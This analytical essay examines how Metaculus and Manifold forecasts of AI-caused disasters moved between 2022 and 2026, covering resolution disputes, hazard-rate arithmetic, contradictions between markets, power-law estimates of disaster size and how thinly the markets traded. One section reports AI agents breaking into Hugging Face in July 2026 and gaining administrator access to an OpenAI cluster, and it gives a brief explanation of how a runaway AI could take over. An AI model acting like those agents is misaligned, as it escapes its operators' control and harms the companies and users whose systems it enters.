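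In June 2026, Polymarket traders disputed whether evidence published after a question's deadline should count. Polymarket had asked whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins in the last week of May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. That day, Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power then backed No, and that one trader claimed to have lost $500,000. An AI accident in the last days of 2031 could cause a similar dispute on Metaculus, because nobody would know its full cost before the deadline.

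### What void and percentage rulings do to traders

Voiding a Manifold market undoes every trade, including any that people have already cashed out. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 Yes shares for Ṁ250 and later sells them for Ṁ450. If moderators void the market, she loses her Ṁ200 profit, and her balance can go below zero if she has already spent it. If the market resolves to 50% instead, she keeps the profit, and everyone who still holds Yes or No shares receives Ṁ0.50 for each one.

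In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, the user dreev argues that traders have less reason to research a question if they expect it to resolve N/A. dreev prefers resolving to a percentage when an event has only partly happened, and warns that N/A resolutions distort the price if they are more likely under one outcome than the other. Eterevsky's rule for borderline years has this flaw. Such a year would resolve No if borderline events did not count, so the rule refunds some bets on Yes that would have lost, but never refunds a losing bet on No.

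Eterevsky may not be able to keep his promise anyway. According to an April 2026 copy of Manifold's *FAQ*, only moderators and staff can void a market, and creators should not count on it. This changes what a share is worth. Take again the trader who sees a 20% chance of a clear disaster in a given year, a 30% chance of only a borderline one and a 50% chance of neither:

| Ruling on a year with only borderline events | Fair price of Yes |
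|---|---|
| No | 20% |
| Void | 29% |
| 50% | 35% |
| Yes | 50% |

Her view of AI is the same in every row.

### How much of a forecast is a guess about the ruling

Forecasters have had few precedents. Both Metaculus questions and all the years on Eterevsky's market were still open in copies from October 2025. cc6's market was open in February 2026 and waterlilly's in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. None of these copies shows a dispute over a final ruling.

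Stricter wording does not necessarily spare traders from guessing how a market's creator will judge an incident. The trader who wanted to bet *The first real AI safety incident* down to 20% later created *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, with stricter criteria. For incidents involving misaligned agents, it requires unambiguous proof that the AI acted maliciously and intentionally. Another trader objected that such evidence never exists, so nothing would resolve Yes, and that the result would reflect the person resolving the market more than the question. The creator replied that official confirmation of the AI's direct involvement would basically be enough.

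Guessing whether a type of event would count matters most when that type accounts for much of the risk. Scrooge McDuck, for example, left undecided whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen. Suppose a trader gives such a pandemic a 4% chance of killing at least 10 million people before 2040, and all other kinds of AI disaster combined a 1% chance. Her probability for that market is then about 5% if the pandemic counts and 1% if it does not. The facts about the laboratory could also remain in dispute for years, as the origin of COVID-19 has.

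Two people could both enter 75% on question 7814 for very different reasons. One might see a 70% chance of a disaster that clearly qualifies and a 10% chance of a doubtful one, which she thinks the administrators would accept half the time. Only 5 of her 75 points depend on the ruling. The other might see a 40% chance of a clear case and a 50% chance of a doubtful one, which he thinks the administrators would accept 70% of the time, so 35 of his 75 points depend on the ruling. The community prediction does not show which of them is more typical. Large accidents usually involve some human lapse, so the second seems at least as plausible, and a substantial part of the 75 to 80% may be a forecast of what Metaculus will count as negligence.

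## How the probabilities moved from 2022 to 2026

Both Metaculus forecasts rose between late 2024 and October 2025. The forecast for question 7814 (100 deaths or $1 billion) went from 75% to 80%, and the forecast for question 21553 (1,000 deaths or $200 billion) went from 25% to 40%.

| Date | Question 7814 | Question 21553 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | no copy | 25%, as quoted by Samotsvety |
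| 22 December 2024 | no copy | 25% (36 forecasters) |
| 22 January 2025 | 75% (135 forecasters) | no copy |
| Early 2025, after DeepSeek's release | 80% | 25% |
| 19 October 2025 | no copy | 40% (41 forecasters) |
| 21 October 2025 | 80% (141 forecasters) | 40% (41 forecasters) |

No stored copy gives a value from 2022 or 2023. Metaculus shows each question's history as a graph, but each copy keeps only the figure for the day it was saved. The earliest figure is Samotsvety's from October 2024, so the record covers about one year of questions that stay open until the end of 2031. The December and January dates come from a search index, so the figures could be slightly older.

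### What the passing of time should do to a forecast

Each month without a disaster leaves less time for one before 2032. A forecaster who thinks AI is as dangerous as she did last year should therefore give a lower probability now. We need to know how much lower to tell whether a change in her forecast reflects news or only the passing of time.

The yearly hazard is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard *h* is the same every year and *T* years remain, the chance of reaching the deadline without a disaster is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The forecast should then be

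*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

and the hazard that a forecast implies is

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

A forecast of 75% with seven years left implies a yearly risk of 1 − 0.25^(1/7), or about 18%. If two years pass without a disaster and the yearly risk stays at 18%, the forecast should fall to 1 − 0.82^5, or about 63%. If the forecast is still 75%, its graph is flat, but the yearly risk implied by the crowd's forecast has risen by a third, to about 24%.

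If the annual hazard had stayed the same, the Metaculus forecast on question 7814 would have fallen from 75% in January 2025 to 71% in October, because less time remained. It rose to 80% instead, which raised the implied annual hazard from 18% to 23%. On question 21553, the passage of time alone would have lowered the forecast from 25% in December 2024 to 22%. It rose to 40%, which doubled the implied annual hazard from 4% to 8%.

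If nothing has happened, a forecast should approach zero as its deadline nears, even if forecasters haven't become more optimistic about AI. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) covered an attack before 2025, and its forecast was down to 0.4% when it closed.

The doubling on question 21553 may reflect a change in who was forecasting more than any news. Metaculus weights recent forecasts so heavily that, if all 41 forecasts were current, the newest eight would carry just over half the total weight. The number of forecasters rose by five between December and October, and those five plus three others could have raised the community prediction to 40% regardless of what the other 33 predicted. On a related question, about a cyberattack on AI systems blacking out part of the United States, the forecast rose from 9% to 11% in two days in October 2025, while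 the number of forecasters rose from 44 to 45.

### When the risk is not the same every year

The formula assumes that the hazard is constant and that the forecaster knows its value. Both assumptions affect how far a forecast should fall. The table shows what three forecasters, who each start at 75% with seven years left, should forecast after two years without a disaster.

| Belief about the yearly hazard | Forecast after two quiet years |
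|---|---|
| 18% every year | 63% |
| Either 10% or 40%, equally likely | 57% |
| Rising from 4% in the first year to 39% in the seventh | 72% |

The forecaster who is unsure about the hazard should lower her probability the most, because two quiet years are also evidence that the hazard is low. They had an 81% chance of happening if the hazard was 10%, but only a 36% chance if it was 40%, so she should now think the lower hazard is a bit more than twice as likely as the higher one. The forecaster who expects the risk to grow hardly changes his probability, because he always thought most of the danger would come later. That view is natural if AI systems are becoming more capable and more companies are using them.

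A flat line on question 7814 could therefore mean either that forecasters became more worried or that they had expected the risk to grow all along. The question has only one deadline, so its forecast cannot show which explanation is right.

Experts seem to expect the hazard to vary over time. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of a major harm by 2050 at 62%. If one happens at all, the experts put the chance of it happening by 2031 at 25%, and by 2035 at 50%. Multiplying these figures gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. That implies a hazard of roughly 3% a year through 2031, 5% a year from 2032 through 2035, and 4% a year afterwards. The multiplication is approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers.

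The formula also works badly for cc6's Manifold market on 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035, because deaths can add up over several years. That market stood at 73% in February 2026, with six traders. If one fleet's total went from 200 to 600 in a year, the price should probably rise, even though the market would still be unresolved and have one year less to run.

### Year by year in Eterevsky's market

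The market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has six deadlines, so its prices can be used to estimate when traders expect such an incident. The hazard for a year is the chance of an incident that year if none has happened before. It equals that year's price minus the previous year's price, divided by the chance that no incident has happened by the end of the previous year. In April 2025, the price was 53% for the end of 2028, 55% for the end of 2029 and 71% for the end of 2030. The hazard was therefore (55 − 53)/(100 − 53), or about 4%, for 2029 and (71 − 55)/(100 − 55), or about 36%, for 2030.

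| Deadline, end of | Price, 7 April 2025 | Expected on 30 October 2025 with no news | Price, 30 October 2025 | Yearly hazard, April | Yearly hazard, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 4% | 8% | 20%* | 38%* |
| 2026 | 34% | 25% | 25% | 22% | 18% |
| 2027 | 45% | 38% | 45% | 17% | 27% |
| 2028 | 53% | 47% | 54% | 15% | 16% |
| 2029 | 55% | 49% | 62% | 4% | 17% |
| 2030 | 71% | 67% | 71% | 36% | 24% |

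*Scaled up from the part of 2025 that remained.

The "no news" column uses the April prices and assumes only that no disaster happened before 30 October. In April, traders gave a 15% chance of a disaster in the rest of 2025. Spread evenly over those months, this comes to about 12% by 30 October, leaving an 88% chance of no disaster by then. The chance of a No for 2026 was 66% in April. Dividing 66 by 88 gives 75%, so the Yes price should have been 25% in October.

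By October, the price for 2026 had dropped from 34% to 25%, exactly as far as the passage of time alone should have taken it, so a headline saying that traders had become less worried about 2026 would have been wrong. The price for 2025 fell from 15% to 8%, but time alone should have taken it to about 4%. The price for 2027 did not move, which left it seven points above its expected value.

The largest difference is for 2029. There is no obvious reason why 2029 should be almost safe and 2030 the most dangerous year. Because the displayed prices are rounded, the April hazard for 2029 could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%, but that is still far below the hazards for the years on either side. Most likely, nobody had made the two prices consistent. A trader who noticed the mismatch could have bid the 2029 price up to 62% without learning anything new about AI.

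The prices in *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* changed between 22 July and 30 October 2025. In copies from 12 and 22 July, all six prices were the same as in April, and the total traded was only Ṁ102 higher. By 30 October, the total had risen by about another Ṁ1,120 and the number of traders had gone from 70 to 71, so one newcomer could have caused much of the change.

A flat price can also reflect a lack of trading rather than a steady judgement about the risk. On Manifold's question about when a rogue AI will cause a million deaths, all eight prices, the total traded (Ṁ338) and the number of traders (eight) were the same in June 2025 and February 2026.

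### Checking a cause against its date

Attributing a change in a forecast to the latest news is justified only if forecasters saw the news before the forecast moved, and if the readings before and after are close enough in time to rule out other causes.

DeepSeek passes the first test for question 7814 because the timing fits. The forecast was 75% on 22 January 2025, investors reacted to DeepSeek's model on 27 January, and the forecast was 80% soon afterwards. But question 21553, which covers the same kind of malfunction, was still at 25% after the release, and a fall in share prices is not a malfunction. A few forecasters updating for unrelated reasons would explain the five-point rise just as well.

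News from October 2025 does not explain the 80% forecast. The Metaculus page that gives this figure also lists articles from 15 to 17 October about AI-assisted cyberattacks and a possible AI bubble, but the forecast had already been at 80% early that year. Question 21553 had risen to 40% on Metaculus by 19 October, but there is no reading between early 2025 and that date. The articles might have contributed to the rise, but so might anything else that happened in those months.

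The waterlilly market on a loss of control that costs more than $100 million in 2026 is easier to date because its two copies are only 20 days apart.

| Date | Price | Traders | Total traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2026 | 22% | 23 | Ṁ2.9k |
| 9 May 2026 | 25% | 26 | Ṁ3k |

The passage of time alone should have lowered the price to about 20%, so the rise after allowing for that was closer to five points than three. Three more people had traded and the total had grown by roughly Ṁ100, which is very little evidence of a wider change of opinion.

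The formula may also overstate how fast this price should fall. Incidents from before the market opened also count, and a trader on Manifold wondered whether one might come to light later. Part of the price may reflect the chance that an unreported loss has already happened, and that part does not shrink steadily as days pass without a reported incident.

### Before and after the break-ins of July 2026

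The attack on Hugging Face is the obvious event to look for in the forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents stopped on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, when other agents gained administrator access to one of its own computing clusters. On 27 July, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the breach as the previous week's news. OpenAI's part in the attack therefore cannot explain a forecast that moved in early July.

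The breach is very unlikely to have influenced the experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, although Axios mentioned it alongside the survey's results. The experts were rating the risks for 2025 to 2030, so they almost certainly answered well before July 2026.

The stored copies of the Metaculus pair, Eterevsky's market and waterlilly's market all predate the attack, so we can't use them to measure its effect. Readers can still compare the live figures with the values we would expect from the last copies. The table gives those values for 7 October 2026, assuming no qualifying disaster and no other news. It also includes a Manifold market, with seven traders, on serious damage to a major company from an AI agent.

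| Question | Last copy | Forecast then | Expected on 7 October 2026 with no news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus 7814 | 21 October 2025 | 80% | 74% |
| Metaculus 21553 | 21 October 2025 | 40% | 35% |
| Eterevsky, end of 2026 | 30 October 2025 | 25% | 5% |
| Eterevsky, end of 2030 | 30 October 2025 | 71% | 63% |
| waterlilly | 9 May 2026 | 25% | 10% |
| Major company | 19 April 2026 | 21% | 8% |

If waterlilly's market were at 20% in early October, for example, it would be five points lower than in May but twice its expected value, which would mean traders had become more worried. However, the last copies of the Metaculus questions were nine months old when the attack happened, and anything in those nine months could have caused a difference of a few points.

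It is unclear whether the attack should have raised or lowered the forecasts. 80,000 Hours reports that the attack did no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers, and argues that future harms could be far more serious. A forecaster who had thought that hundreds of agents could not cooperate in a real attack should raise their estimate, while one who had expected any attack on that scale to cost hundreds of millions of dollars has a reason to lower theirs.

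The Forecasting Research Institute has figures from before and after the attack, but for a much larger disaster and from different forecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its human experts gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population by 2050. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of four AI models' forecasts on a similar question. Their median on 10 September was 6%.

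The difference between the human experts' 2% before the attack and the models' 6% after it could easily come from the choice of forecasters, so it doesn't show that the attack tripled the risk. The models themselves differed widely, although they made their forecasts on the same day. Opus 5 gave 1.5%, which is less than the experts had given, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

Changes in AIRO's own probabilities will need the same care. The dashboard uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. When a new model replaces an old one, the median can change without any new information about the danger. In October, Harford (2026) reported in *The problem with P(doom)* that the figure for 2050 was less than 5%. That could reflect a real update since September, a change of models or a loose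 summary.

AIRO has one useful way to test a claimed cause in advance. The models forecast the best score on the index six months ahead, then estimate how a higher or lower score would change their risk forecasts. In September, the forecast for March 2027 was a score of 176. With the score set at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. If the actual score is close to that level and the catastrophe forecast triples, faster progress would explain only part of the rise.

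The attack may have affected public attention more than forecasts. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Harford wonders whether the post drew so much attention because it came after the attack, and notes that AI insiders had voiced similar fears before. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, was warning about the technology when he left Google in 2023.

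Harford sees more value in AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, starting at £1 billion or 1,000 lives, because people can observe whether these happen. These losses are also much closer to the Metaculus thresholds than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, although AIRO adds up the harm from many incidents instead of asking about one event. The dashboard launched two months after the attack, so it has no figure from before the attack to compare, but it will have one for the next incident.

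## Checking whether the probabilities agree with one another

Nobody can mark a forecast for 2040 right or wrong today. But two forecasts can contradict each other, and then at least one of them must be wrong. If every event that would resolve question A as Yes would also resolve question B as Yes, A cannot be the more probable of the two. For AI disasters, this gives three rules:

- A higher threshold cannot be likelier than a lower one, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000.
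- An earlier deadline cannot be likelier than a later one.
- A narrower cause cannot be likelier than a wider one, so malfunctions alone cannot be more probable than malfunctions and misuse together.

Each rule assumes the two questions are otherwise the same. The rules apply only within one person's beliefs or one site's prices, since two crowds can disagree without either contradicting itself.

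### Contradictions in Scrooge McDuck's markets

In early 2025, Manifold traders gave a 56% chance to an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people before 2029, and a 55% chance to one that kills at least 1,000. Both markets belonged to Scrooge McDuck's ladder. A comparison of Manifold and Metaculus forecasts pointed out at the time that these probabilities cannot both be right.

A trader could have profited from the mistake without any opinion about AI. She could have bought a Yes share on 1,000 deaths for Ṁ0.55 and a No share on 10,000 deaths for Ṁ0.44, paying Ṁ0.99 in total. The No share pays Ṁ1 if there is no disaster, the Yes share pays Ṁ1 if a disaster kills more than 10,000 people, and both pay if the toll is in between. The guaranteed profit is only Ṁ0.01 per pair, and her own bets would soon have corrected the prices.

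Scrooge McDuck's "before 2040" ladder on Manifold involves a much larger contradiction. A copy from 15 April 2025 shows a 36% probability of 10,000 deaths before 2040, 20 points below the early-2025 probability of the same toll before 2029. The later deadline allows eleven more years, so its probability should have been at least as high. The two figures were recorded some weeks apart, but the 2029 probability would have had to fall by 20 points in that time to remove the contradiction.

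The prices for 1,000 deaths are in the right order, at 55% before 2029 and 60% before 2040, but they are hard to believe together. They imply that such a disaster is more likely than not within about four years, but that if it has not happened by the start of 2029, it has only an 11% chance of happening in the following eleven years.

### How large the disasters would be

Within the 2040 ladder, all eight prices fall in the right order. They also contain an estimate of how large AI disasters would be. To extract it, we first need to convert each probability into an expected number of disasters, because a 78% chance of at least one disaster leaves room for two or three. If disasters happen independently of each other, the chance of none is e^(−*λ*), where *λ* is the expected number. A price of *p* therefore implies

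*λ* = −ln(1 − *p*).

For 100 deaths, this is −ln(0.22), or about 1.5 disasters before 2040.

| Deaths, at least | Price | Expected number of disasters | Share that also reach the next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 1.51 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.92 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.45 | 77% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 0.34 | 84% |
| 1 million | 25% | 0.29 | 69% |
| 10 million | 18% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 100 million | 16% | 0.17 | 42% |
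| 1 billion | 7% | 0.07 | |

Under a power law, the expected number of disasters with at least *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−*a*), where *a* is the tail exponent, so the last column would show the same share in every row. A smaller *a* means a flatter curve. From the first row to the last, the expected number falls by a factor of about 21 over seven tenfold steps, which gives *a* = log₁₀(21)/7, or about 0.19. A least-squares line through all eight points gives 0.17.

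This is far flatter than the curves for wars and terrorism. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) fits a power law with an exponent of 1.53 to the 51 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 with at least 7,061 battle deaths. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) gives an exponent of 2.4 for terrorist attacks with at least ten deaths. These exponents describe the chance of a toll of exactly *x*, so we subtract one from each to compare them with the ladder, which counts tolls of at least *x*.

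| | Tail exponent | Share that reach ten times the threshold | Median size, as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disasters, 2040 ladder | 0.19 | 65% | about 40 |
| Interstate wars | 0.53 | 30% | 3.7 |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 4% | 1.6 |

Whole wars are a better comparison than single attacks, because Scrooge McDuck adds up the deaths from one glitch over several months. The choice makes a large difference to the exponent, which *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) puts at about 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars but around 2.5 for the separate events within a war.

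A flat curve means that a deadly AI event would often be enormous. The ladder's prices imply that 19% of AI disasters that kill at least 100 people would kill at least a million, and about 5% would kill at least a billion. With the exponent for wars, those shares would be 0.8% and about 0.02%.

The probabilities also imply that a very deadly AI disaster is more likely than an equally deadly war. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance that some war in the next 100 years will have at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million. At a constant rate, that is about an 8% chance between April 2025 and the end of 2039. The ladder gives a 16 to 18% chance of an AI disaster of that size, about twice as high. The comparison is inexact because battle deaths leave out civilians.

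### A power law or a jump

Scrooge McDuck created the ladder to show a curve of this kind. Scrooge McDuck argues that plagues, financial disasters and wars all roughly follow power laws, with the worst events far larger than medium-sized ones, so forecasters should start by assuming AI deaths will too. The curve might be "spikier" than usual, because events could start to happen much faster. But Scrooge McDuck doubts that anyone knows enough to predict some hacked bank accounts and a few deaths from self-driving cars, followed within a few years by the death of everyone.

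Some people expect such a jump. Manifold traders put a 5% chance on AI killing more than 5% of humans within three months before 2030. Yudkowsky commented there that in most such cases "AI kills everyone". He thought it much less likely that AI would kill half a billion people and leave Manifold able to pay out. An AI that could kill that many people despite their resistance might have little reason to stop, or people might be unable to stop it.

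The table below compares the ladder with two simple models that both start at 78% for 100 deaths. In the first, disasters follow the power law for wars. In the second, there is a 16% chance that AI kills everyone, and the remaining disasters follow the same power law.

| Deaths, at least | Manifold price | Exponent for wars | Exponent for wars plus a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
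| 1,000 | 60% | 36% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 12% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 4% | 19% |
| 1 million | 25% | 1% | 17% |
| 10 million | 18% | 0.3% | 16% |
| 100 million | 16% | 0.1% | 16% |
| 1 billion | 7% | 0.03% | 16% |

From 10,000 deaths to 100 million, the prices are much closer to the jump model. But the drop from 16% to 7% between the top two thresholds does not fit that model, because an AI that kills everyone passes both. The drop may come from traders holding different views, or from the difficulty of collecting on a Yes bet after a billion deaths.

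Metaculus forecasters were also divided in early 2025 on how likely an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity would be to kill at least 95%. Their median answer was 50%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 87.5%. The power law for wars would give 30%.

The history of terrorism gives some support to Scrooge McDuck's starting point. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007) found that one distribution fits small and large attacks alike, even though the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack. Clauset and Woodard estimated that an attack of that size had an 11 to 35% chance of happening between 1968 and 2007.

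Research on wars also suggests that a small event can become a huge one without a separate cause. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found that fighting is about as likely to become ten times deadlier from one year to the next as ten times less deadly. The largest wars are the few that escalate repeatedly. Very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, but very large interstate wars do not, and we don't know which pattern a runaway AI system would follow.

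*Dragon-kings* (2012) takes its title from Sornette's term for extreme events that a power law fitted to smaller events may miss because a different mechanism produces them. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses AI systems that change abruptly when a control parameter crosses a threshold, and shows that random fluctuations near the threshold can produce heavy-tailed damage. A jump in a system's behaviour can therefore cause a power law in the damage, so the jump and power-law views can be compatible.

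The weakness in Scrooge McDuck's argument is that "some sort of power law" rules out very little. The tail exponents for terrorism and war are already far apart. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) describes pandemics as extremely fat-tailed, and *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) puts their tail exponent below 1. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that distributions without a fat tail could fit them equally well. The shape of the distribution is still unsettled after 2,500 years of epidemics, so a few years of data certainly can't settle it for AI incidents.

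*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a more recent paper on insuring AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest loss from a single incident is rising. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers make little effort to control the extreme risks. This is a reason to expect a flatter curve than today's incidents suggest, but the paper does not estimate an exponent to compare with 0.19.

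### Subtracting one Metaculus forecast from another

The comparison of Manifold and Metaculus forecasts also estimates the chance of a disaster that falls between the thresholds of the two Metaculus questions. It subtracts the 25% on question 21553 (1,000 deaths or $200 billion) from the 80% on question 7814 (100 deaths or $1 billion) and gets 55%.

The subtraction is valid because any event that satisfies question 21553 also satisfies question 7814. It gives the chance that the largest disaster before 2032 will fall between the two thresholds. The chance of at least one such medium-sized disaster is higher, because it includes cases where a larger one also happens. If disasters are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.20/0.75, or about 73%.

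The subtraction also treats two medians as if they were one person's beliefs. Suppose that three people forecast both questions:

| Forecaster | Question 7814 | Question 21553 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 25% | 65 points |
| B | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| C | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 20 points |

The medians are 55 points apart, but the median forecaster sees a gap of only 20. Means do not have this problem when the same people answer both questions. In copies from around the turn of 2025, the mean on Metaculus question 7814 was about 34 points above the mean on question 21553, while the medians differed by 50. The means are not fully comparable either, because far fewer people had answered question 21553.

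By October 2025, Metaculus had question 7814 at 80% and question 21553 at 40%, so the same subtraction would give 40%. Converted to expected numbers of disasters, those forecasts imply that about 32% of the disasters that satisfy question 7814 would also satisfy question 21553. The implied tail exponent is 0.50 if the disasters qualify through deaths, where question 21553's threshold is ten times higher, and 0.22 if they qualify through money, where it is 200 times higher. Both exponents also imply a flatter curve than the one for wars, though only slightly flatter for deaths.

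### The mean of the Carlini market

The expected value of 142 thousand deaths or $142 billion in the December 2025 copy of Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* comes almost entirely from the open-ended top band. In the table, each lower band's contribution is its price times its midpoint, and the top band's contribution is the rest of the expected value.

| Thousands of deaths or billions of dollars | Price | Contribution to the mean |
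|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 64% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 14% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6% | 0.05 |
| 1 to 10 | 5% | 0.28 |
| 10 to 100 | 5% | 2.75 |
| More than 100 | 5% | about 139 |

To contribute 139, disasters in the highest band must average about 2.8 million deaths or $2.8 trillion. Nothing in the traders' prices supports that figure, because they are compatible with any average from 100,000 deaths to the deaths of all 8 billion people alive. The overall mean would be about 8,000 deaths at the low end of that range and about 400 million at the high end.

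The 2040 ladder has the same problem. Under a power law with a tail exponent below 1, the mean is infinite unless something caps the largest event. The chance of reaching a stated threshold is a better single number to take from such a market, such as the 15% chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in the Carlini market.

### Contradiction or difference in wording

When one question's price looks too high beside another's, a reader can check whether the two prices conflict by looking for an event that would count for the higher-priced question but not the other. If there is no such event, they contradict each other.

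Three Manifold markets on a rogue AI that kills a million people can be compared directly, because they use the same rules on cause and on adding up deaths. In April 2025, *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* was at 10% for a 2040 deadline. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, which splits the same risk by period, gave 3% for the years before 2030, 7% for 2030–34 and 5% for 2035–39, or 15% in total. These figures contradict each other, unless the prices changed between April and June, the date of the earliest copy of the second market. For a 2045 deadline, the split market's total is 22%, close to the 24% on Manifold's separate market for that deadline.

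Scrooge McDuck's market gave a million deaths before 2040 a 25% chance, compared with 10% for a rogue AI. A disaster whose operators had ignored a known danger could count for Scrooge McDuck's market but not for the rogue AI markets. This difference in wording is a reason to expect a higher probability in Scrooge McDuck's market, but we can't tell from it whether the gap should be 15 percentage points.

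Another Manifold market from early 2025 gave a 32% chance to an AI disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, compared with Scrooge McDuck's 25% for a million deaths before 2040. This doesn't necessarily break the rule on deadlines, because a criminal's AI-assisted cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody could count toward the 32% but not the 25%. Axios reports expert estimates for nearly the same thresholds over five years, including 21.5% for the most dangerous of 24 risks. The chance that at least one of these risks causes a catastrophe must be at least that high, so 32% is not obviously excessive. The comparison is approximate because the experts also counted intangible harm.

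The market on a million deaths or $1 trillion before 2070 stood at 44%. According to the comparison, forecasters expected a large share of the risk to come after 2030. The prices put that share at 12 of the 44 points or more, because a disaster that reaches the $1 trillion threshold also reaches the $100 billion one, so at most 32 points can belong to the years before 2030. But the market with the 2070 deadline covers any "AI related" disaster, while the other requires harm "directly attributable to AI", so some of the 12 points may come from the broader wording instead of the later deadline.

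When different people answer differently worded questions, a gap between their probabilities may come from disagreement. Samotsvety's 10% for a million AI-caused deaths covers ten years. At the same rate, it would be about 14% by the end of 2039, still well below the 25% on Scrooge McDuck's market. The wording does not explain this gap, because Samotsvety's question lets deaths from separate incidents within a year add up, which should make its figure higher.

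Whether two markets agree can depend on how an ambiguous phrase is read. Eterevsky's market, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, has a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion. That lies between two of the Carlini market's thresholds, 100 deaths or $100 million (35%) and 1,000 deaths or $1 billion (15%), so Eterevsky's probability should be between 15% and 35%. In October 2025, it was 25% for the end of 2026 and 45% for the end of 2027. If the Carlini market's "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, the two markets agree. If it includes all of 2027, Eterevsky's 45% is ten points too high, and the next thing to check is the Carlini market's requirement that all the harm occur within three days.

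## How few people and how little money set the price

The Carlini market's expected value of 142 thousand deaths came from three traders on Manifold, who had traded Ṁ86 in total. Eterevsky's market, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, had 71 traders, but they spread their bets over six yearly deadlines.

| Market | Date of copy | Traders | Total traded | Liquidity | Value at Ṁ100 to the dollar |
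|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eterevsky, $1 billion or 100 deaths | 30 October 2025 | 71 | Ṁ5,068 | not shown | $51 |
| waterlilly, loss of control | 9 May 2026 | 26 | about Ṁ3,000 | about Ṁ1,100 | $30 |
| Scrooge McDuck, 10 million deaths | 15 April 2025 | 9 | Ṁ262 | not shown | $2.62 |
| Yoae, 500 deaths | 15 December 2025 | 6 | Ṁ103 | not shown | $1.03 |
| Carlini, bands of harm | 16 December 2025 | 3 | Ṁ86 | Ṁ175 | $0.86 |

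### What the figures measure

The copies show these numbers without labels. Waterlilly's market on Manifold has the figures 26, Ṁ1.1k and Ṁ3k at the top. The first is the number of traders. The second is almost certainly liquidity, the money available to take the other side of a trade, and the third is the total traded. Another Manifold market, *Polymarket exceeds $6B trading volume in June 2026?*, supports this reading. Its two sums are Ṁ100 and Ṁ220, and a round number is more likely in the liquidity pool, which receives the creator's fee, than in a total of many bets. Where a copy shows only one sum, as for the 10-million-death market on Manifold, it is probably the total traded.

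The dollar values are rough because the price of mana has changed. A user commenting on Manifold's *Mana should go out of the system to avoid inflation* (2025) recalls that the site sold mana at 100 to the dollar, then 1,000, then 100 again. The first change came in 2024, when *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* urged users to give their mana to charity before it lost value. At 100 to the dollar, all the trading in the five markets comes to about $85, but any trades made when the rate was 1,000 were worth a tenth as much.

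The traders may have had even less than $85 at stake, because Manifold does not let anyone convert mana to cash. Manifold ran a separate system of cash prizes for a while, but told its investors in 2025 that it had shut this down.

Real-money markets can be far larger. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes one from early 2026 in which several thousand people had invested $6 million on whether Ali Khamenei would lose power in Iran. The $6 million is about 70,000 times the total for the five AI markets. Polymarket users had also put $686,000 into a market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in one week.

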